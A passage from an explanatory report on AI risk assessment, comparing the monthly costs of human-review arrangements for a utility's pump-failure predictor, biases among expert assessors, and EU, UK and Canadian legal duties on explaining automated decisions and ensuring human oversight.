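| Operator sees the recommendation | 19 | 96 | 885 | €114,200 |
| Operator also sees an explanation | 18 | 80 | 902 | €106,000 |
| Operator answers first | 17 | 96 | 887 | €104,200 |

Making operators answer first gives the lowest loss, although it produces 15 fewer correct decisions than explanations do. It prevents one more missed failure, which saves €5,000, but causes 16 more needless stops, which cost €3,200. A utility that chose by accuracy would pick explanations and lose €1,800 more a month.

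The table leaves out the operators' wages, which matter when the differences are so small. An operator who only sees the recommendation saves €1,800 a month compared with no operator, but spends 40 hours checking. The check therefore loses money if an operator costs more than €45 an hour. Answering first saves another €1,800 compared with explanations, but judging every pump first would take 167 hours instead of 40, so the saving would be about €14 for each extra hour. With wages included, explanations would probably be cheaper.

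Assuming equal acceptance rates can also be misleading. Suppose operators still accept 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but these include 17 of the 20 wrong "continue" recommendations and 53 of the 80 wrong shutdowns. Then 22 failing pumps stay in service, and the loss rises to €128,600, which is €12,600 more than with no operator.

### When the costs or the rates change

The best arrangement depends on how much a missed failure costs compared with a needless stop. The next table shows the monthly loss for three pairs of these costs.

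| Cost of a missed failure and a needless stop | System alone | Operator | With explanation | Answers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 and €200 | €116,000 | €114,200 | €106,000 | €104,200 |
| €5,000 and €400 | €132,000 | €133,400 | €122,000 | €123,400 |
| €1,000 and €200 | €36,000 | €38,200 | €34,000 | €36,200 |

Answering first is better than explanations only if a missed failure costs more than 16 times as much as a needless stop. This is true only in the first row, where it costs 25 times as much, compared with 12.5 times in the second and 5 times in the third. At the prices in the last two rows, the ordinary human check is also worse than no check. Explanations are better than the system alone at any prices, because they leave fewer failing pumps running and cause no more needless stops.

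The utility therefore only has to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 16 to 1, not on whether a missed failure costs €5,000 or €6,000.

Errors in the measured rates are a bigger problem. If operators accept 80% of wrong recommendations instead of 70%, the loss rises by €11,600, which is more than the gap between the ordinary check and answering first. A test with 81 wrong cases has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, so it cannot show which of the three human arrangements is cheapest. Each percentage point matters even more in the acceptance rate for right recommendations, where it changes the loss by €6,600 because the rate applies to 900 recommendations a month. The assessor should repeat the calculation at both ends of each margin and report the range.

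Rare disasters make the total loss hard to estimate. Suppose one missed failure in 1,000 cuts off a hospital and costs €2 million. This adds €2,000 to the average cost of a missed failure, and therefore between €34,000 and €40,000 to the monthly loss. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess that the utility could not check for years. The ranking of the four arrangements stays the same, because a higher cost per missed failure strengthens the case for the arrangement that misses the fewest failures. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the totals, which the utility would need to decide whether the system is acceptable at all.

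Expressing these risks in money makes them easier to compare with the other risks managers face. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that, for this reason, recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. But a calculation that covers only the organisation's own costs can be badly wrong for decisions about people. If a lender wrongly refuses a good applicant, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a home. The assessor should count the applicant's loss too, or at least show it on a separate line.

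### Bias among the assessors

The people who score the risks also make errors of judgement. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence from several fields on whether expert estimates of safety risks are valid. They conclude that experts plausibly deserve special weight only where they understand the local causes well. A pump engineer can explain how a worn bearing leads to a seized pump, but would find it much harder to estimate how often a tired colleague will accept a wrong recommendation.

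Experts get better at estimating when they find out whether they were right, but in safety work they seldom find out. Rae and Alexander describe an experiment in which insurance underwriters, who dealt with death rates at work, estimated them only slightly better than lay people did. According to other research they cite, even this advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer until later. Experts also tend to be overconfident, giving narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

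Anchoring affects scoring panels as well as operators. If the most senior engineer opens the meeting by saying "severity 8", the others will probably stay close to 8. Rae and Alexander recommend asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate. The moderator can also have everyone write down their ratings before anybody speaks.

The documents the panel reads can also bias its scores, because experts give more weight to causes they have read about in detail. If the supplier's documents contain 30 pages on sensor faults and one sentence on human review, the panel will probably overrate the risk of sensor faults. Experts may also interpret vague terms such as "medium likelihood" and "rare" differently. The utility should therefore define each rating by a count. For example, an occurrence rating of 4 could mean 10 to 30 cases per 1,000 pumps.

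Splitting a risk into three ratings, as FMEA does, has mixed support. It makes the reasoning visible and lets different specialists rate what they know, but people may misunderstand which part they are rating. For example, someone asked to rate "detection" might think of detection by the vibration sensor when the moderator meant detection by the operator.

Using several experts helps because some of their errors can cancel out when their estimates are averaged. Suppose five assessors who have not seen the test results estimate what share of wrong recommendations operators accept. They say 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, and the true figure is 70%. The individual estimates are off by 40 percentage points on average, but their average, 38%, is off by 32. The one estimate that is too high offsets part of the error in the four that are too low.

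Averaging would not have helped without the fifth assessor. The other four average 25%, which is wrong by 45 points, the same as their average individual error. A group discussion could easily lead to this result if the others persuaded the one pessimist to give way. Rae and Alexander call this tendency groupthink, but add that discussion can also expose faulty reasoning and spread useful information. They advise groups to share their knowledge as well as their numbers, to hear minority views, and to let people revise their estimates afterwards. The revised estimates can then be combined in a plain average. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that fuzzy logic, neural networks or other complicated ways of processing expert opinions work any better.

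### A published attempt at scoring transparency

Published assessments that score both explainability and human bias in a working system seem to be rare, partly because of secrecy. In *Measuring adherence to AI ethics*, Pokholkova, Boch and colleagues (2024) observe that the quality of existing assessments is hard to judge because companies keep them behind non-disclosure agreements. Their own study comes closest, but it covers explainability and not human bias. At a workshop, they asked experts in AI development, ethics, finance and regulation to score the transparency of AI credit scoring.

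In this method, the experts first give an intuitive verdict on a five-step scale from "critically low" to "excellent". They then agree on five measurable characteristics, decide what value of each would count as low, good and so on, and give each characteristic a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall score is the sum of each characteristic's current value multiplied by its weight, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A workshop with 15 to 20 people takes about four hours. It would take at least eight with twice as many characteristics and twice as many steps on the scale.

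Agreeing on numerical criteria seems to make people stricter. In an earlier workshop that used this method to assess engineering students' commitment to sustainable development, around half of the experts' intuitive ratings were above "low", but none were after they set numerical criteria. The first impressions may have been too generous or the criteria too demanding, and there was no outside measure to show which. Pokholkova and colleagues accept that the accuracy of such a score can't be verified, and they warn that senior participants may sway the rest.

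Another weakness of a weighted sum is that high scores on other characteristics can offset a low score for faithful explanations. Suppose a lender's system scores 1 on four characteristics, such as publishing its data sources and answering applicants promptly, and 0 on a fifth, whether its explanations are faithful. With equal weights it gets 0.8 overall, although every reason it gives to applicants may be false. A minimum score for faithfulness would prevent this.

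The workshop scored transparency but not how readily a lender's staff follow the credit score. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022), a paper from IBM Research, has the same gap. It lists five kinds of risk that an assessor could measure from a model and its data alone: performance, fairness, privacy, robustness against attack, and explainability. A list limited to such risks excludes operators' biases. The researchers found many tools that produce explanations but still saw a need for ways to measure how explainable a model is, especially for the people who receive the explanations.

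Piorkowski and colleagues also say that a good measure should give the same result whoever takes it, measure what it is meant to measure, and improve when the system improves. A panel's transparency score of 0.6 may fail the first test, and the override rate fails the last, since it can stay at 2% whether or not operators are attentive. The share of wrong recommendations that operators accept does better on all three. The utility could record that share for each type of recommendation, with its margin of error, and note whether the explanations passed the checks against the model. A low share should not make up for explanations that failed, because the operators may have caught the mistakes by other means.

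## Meeting the legal duties on explanation and human oversight

An organisation that has measured and reduced its risks must still show that it met its legal duties. The EU imposes the most detailed duties, and three of its laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about people that use their personal data. The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to the harm they could do, and the revised Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to consumers.

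A lender that uses a credit score can come under all three. The invented utility's system makes decisions about pumps, not people, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply to it. The GDPR does cover the utility's records of how long each operator spends on a recommendation, because they are personal data.

### Which systems are high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties on explanation and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as sorting CVs, scoring credit or acting as a safety component in the water supply. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a surgical robot.

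The pump system is therefore high-risk if it is a safety component, a term that the EU narrowed in 2026. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI that serves only purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The utility would have a weak case for claiming that its system merely saves on repairs, because a missed failure might cut off a hospital's supply.

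The utility should put its reasoning in writing either way. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most teams have opinions about whether their system is high-risk, but few have a written policy or an approved decision.

### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

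| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | GDPR rights to information about automated decisions and to human review |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 20 November 2026 | Right to an explanation of automated credit assessments, under the national laws that implement the Consumer Credit Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
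| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already in use when the duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. A private utility that installs its pump system in 2027 and leaves the design alone may therefore never come under the high-risk rules. Its lawyers would have to decide whether retraining the model counts as a significant change. If a manufacturer builds the model into the pump as a safety component, the requirements will instead come from the EU's machinery rules, which the European Commission has to extend by August 2028.

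The duty concerning staff's understanding of AI covers all AI systems, so it already applies to the utility. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" and only have to support its development.

The starting date of Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation, is less clear. The amendment did not postpone the article, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also suggests that nobody can use the right before then. A company that receives a request should not rely on the later date, because another law may already entitle the person to an explanation.

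Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticises the amendment for only delaying its requirements. For an assessor, the delay has one advantage, which is that organisations can prepare now for Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 because the amendment did not change them.

Companies will have to meet these duties without much official guidance. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. By October 2026 only one such standard existed for AI systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). There is still none for human oversight.

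### What the supplier must provide

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops or markets a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Articles 9, 13 and 14 bind the provider.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and test the result. It is easy to foresee that operators may approve almost everything, so an assessor should check what the supplier's risk file says about what happens after a wrong recommendation. A file on the pump system that reported 90% accuracy, but not that operators accept 70% of the errors, would leave out much of the risk.

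Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and oversight measures, and any information deployers need to interpret the output. The article does not require an interpretable model or any particular explanation method. The utility's instructions should at least include the fact that "continue" is wrong for about one pump in 41.

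Article 14 is about human oversight. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
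- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

An assessor can check most of these by watching an operator try them. The last needs some thought at a water utility, because stopping the software should not stop the pumps. A safe state might mean the pumps keep running under the fixed vibration limit.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for police and border control. It is stricter than most, but two people who see the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

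### What the organisation using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the utility itself to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who needs ten minutes to judge a pump but gets 2.4 arguably lacks that support.

The utility must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This duty applies to the recruiters who believe that their tools merely support decisions.

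Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for purposes such as credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Critical infrastructure is exempt, so the pump system does not need an assessment. A bank that has already assessed the same points under data protection law may now reuse that work.

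### How a person can find out why

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When one of these exceptions applies, people can usually ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

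Lawyers argued for years about whether this gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the regulation's introduction and is not binding by itself. Two judgments have since settled much of the argument.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treated the credit score as a decision in itself, so the agency has to explain it. The score also has to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22, even though a bank employee signs the refusal.

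*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the second case, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her meaningful information, but the court responsible for enforcing the ruling did not know what the company should hand over.

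In February 2025 the CJEU answered that the company must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied", clearly enough for CK to see which of her data the company used and how. Disclosing the algorithm, or describing every step of the calculation, is not enough, because she could not understand either. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly what a counterfactual explanation does.

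Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant whose file shows three missed payments. The lender would fail the court's test by sending her the model's 200 weights, or by telling her only that her score was too low. A better letter would say that the model used her income, debts and payment record, that the missed payments lowered her score most, and that she would have got the loan with only one missed payment. If she had in fact missed only one, she would then know to contest the payment record.

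The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement, although the court did not use that term. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would describe a procedure the lender did not apply. The lender should therefore rerun the model with one missed payment before it sends the letter.

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had cited trade secrets. A company can still do so, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude the right whenever a trade secret is at stake.

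Since 20 November 2026, Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive has also given borrowers the right to ask the lender for a clear explanation of a credit assessment, give their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, which depends on a solely automated decision, this right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by showing that an employee studied the file.

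| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Those based on the output of most Annex III systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights |
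| Who explains | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What they explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues in a commentary that the article may therefore add little to the GDPR. It could still matter in recruitment, because a decision is not solely automated if a manager seriously considers a candidate's score before deciding. Article 86 may then be the only one of these rights that applies. The law firm Steptoe notes that Article 86 excludes safety components in the water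 supply, so a household that loses its water because of the pump system cannot use this right.

### Whether a duty of awareness can work

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They support action against automation bias but doubt that the Act places the duty on the right people, or that anyone can enforce it.

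Only the provider has an explicit duty to make operators aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias also comes from workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the deployer's duties in Article 26 as covering the causes within its control. This reading is sensible, since no provider can give the utility's operators more than 2.4 minutes per pump, but it is not explicit in the Act.

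Awareness is also a weak remedy, since physicians still followed planted errors after 20 hours of AI training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a supplier could not comply with Article 14 just by adding a warning to the manual, because the article requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Their argument is persuasive, but no court has yet ruled on it.

Proving that automation bias caused a wrong decision is even harder. The decision alone is rarely enough evidence, and re-enacting the work as an experiment after a dispute would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions, for instance by looking for suspiciously short decision times.

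Organisations that make many similar decisions can do better by testing their oversight beforehand. The utility's planted cases would show whether its oversight works, though they would not prove what caused a particular mistake.

This depends on knowing the right answer, and in recruitment there may not be one. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a tool that its supplier considers fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the tool misses the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%. The employer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not require it to follow the supplier's threshold.

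The Act also mentions only one bias, automation bias. A supplier worried about it might encourage operators to reject more advice, including good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers may have accepted this to keep people in charge. At the utility, however, wrongly cancelling a shutdown leaves a failing pump running, just as wrongly accepting "continue" does.

Another gap is that suppliers can exempt some Annex III systems from the high-risk category themselves, without advance approval. They can do this, for example, if the system only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. People may still follow the system's output.

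Laux and Ruschemeier want the coming standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist verified by psychologists. They say that testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard" but expect little support for making it compulsory. They also warn that meeting the AI Act's oversight duties does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender that trains its staff about automation bias still makes automated decisions under that article if a credit score largely determines who gets a loan.

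### Whether technical explanations satisfy the law

Some recent papers question whether the usual explanation methods give people what the law entitles them to. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) examines credit scoring, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" and argues for "justifiable AI" instead. An explanation can be accurate without justifying the decision. If a model refuses people because of their postcode, an accurate explanation will identify the postcode as the reason, but that does not make it an acceptable one.

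Freiesleben and colleagues, who showed that popular methods cannot prove a decision wrong, also note that the right to contest is central to Article 22 but is barely specified in the GDPR. They suggest that if decision makers cannot give people enough support to contest a decision, automating it at all may be questionable.

The CJEU, however, asked for an account that lets people understand and challenge the decision, not for proof of error. The applicant with the wrong payment record can do both. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) also wants explanations under Article 86 to enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The explanation has to lead to a review in which somebody can correct the facts and change the outcome.

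The critics are right about errors that a person cannot see in her own file. If the model underestimates the creditworthiness of everyone who has recently changed jobs, an applicant may recognise every fact in her letter and still not know that the model is unreliable for people like her. Only the lender, an auditor or a regulator can find this error, by comparing predictions with outcomes for many borrowers. A lender needs those comparisons even if it sends good letters.

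### The UK and Canada

The UK had the same rule as Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it. Organisations can now make solely automated decisions more freely, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

These safeguards depend on whether there was meaningful human involvement. The UK regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person could really influence the decision before it took effect, and had the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The EU court looked instead at how closely outcomes follow the score. A lender in both markets needs evidence of what its staff could do and how often the result differed from the score.

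Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a system and to publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to its effects on people and how reversible those effects are. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The duty to explain becomes stricter as the level rises.

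The directive also covers systems that only assist officials, which avoids arguments about whether a decision was "solely" automated. But it does not bind banks or private employers. Its strongest safeguard is also a human decision, which may change little if the official follows the system's advice.

### Evidence to keep on file

To show human oversight, the file should record what the overseer knew, what they could do and what they did. IAPP points out that naming an overseer in an organisation chart is not enough.

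| Question from a regulator or court | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| Why is the system high-risk, or not? | A dated and approved note on its purpose, its actual use and the harm if it fails |
| Did anyone manage the risks? | The supplier's risk file, the organisation's own scores with the test results behind them, and any impact assessments |
| Could operators interpret the output? | The supplier's instructions, and a record of operators using them on real cases |
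| Could operators disagree? | Their training records, written authority to override, and the time they get per case compared with the time a proper check takes |
| Did they catch mistakes? | Acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, with margins of error, and the results of planted cases |
| Was the explanation true? | The checks against the model, repeated after each retraining |
| Could the person challenge the decision? | The explanation sent, the data used, any complaint, and who reviewed it with what result |
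| Did anyone act on problems? | Monitoring reports, warnings to the supplier or authorities, and decisions to suspend the system |

The six-month minimum for logs is too short for many disputes. CK's case took years, and a rejected candidate may take months to discover that software was involved. But data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, so the organisation should set a retention period for each kind of record and write down the reason.

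The organisation should also keep each version of the model, with the settings and thresholds it used. Suppose the lender retrains its model in March and an applicant asks in May about a refusal in February. The new model might approve her, or refuse her for a different reason. Without the old version, the lender cannot check the procedure it actually applied.
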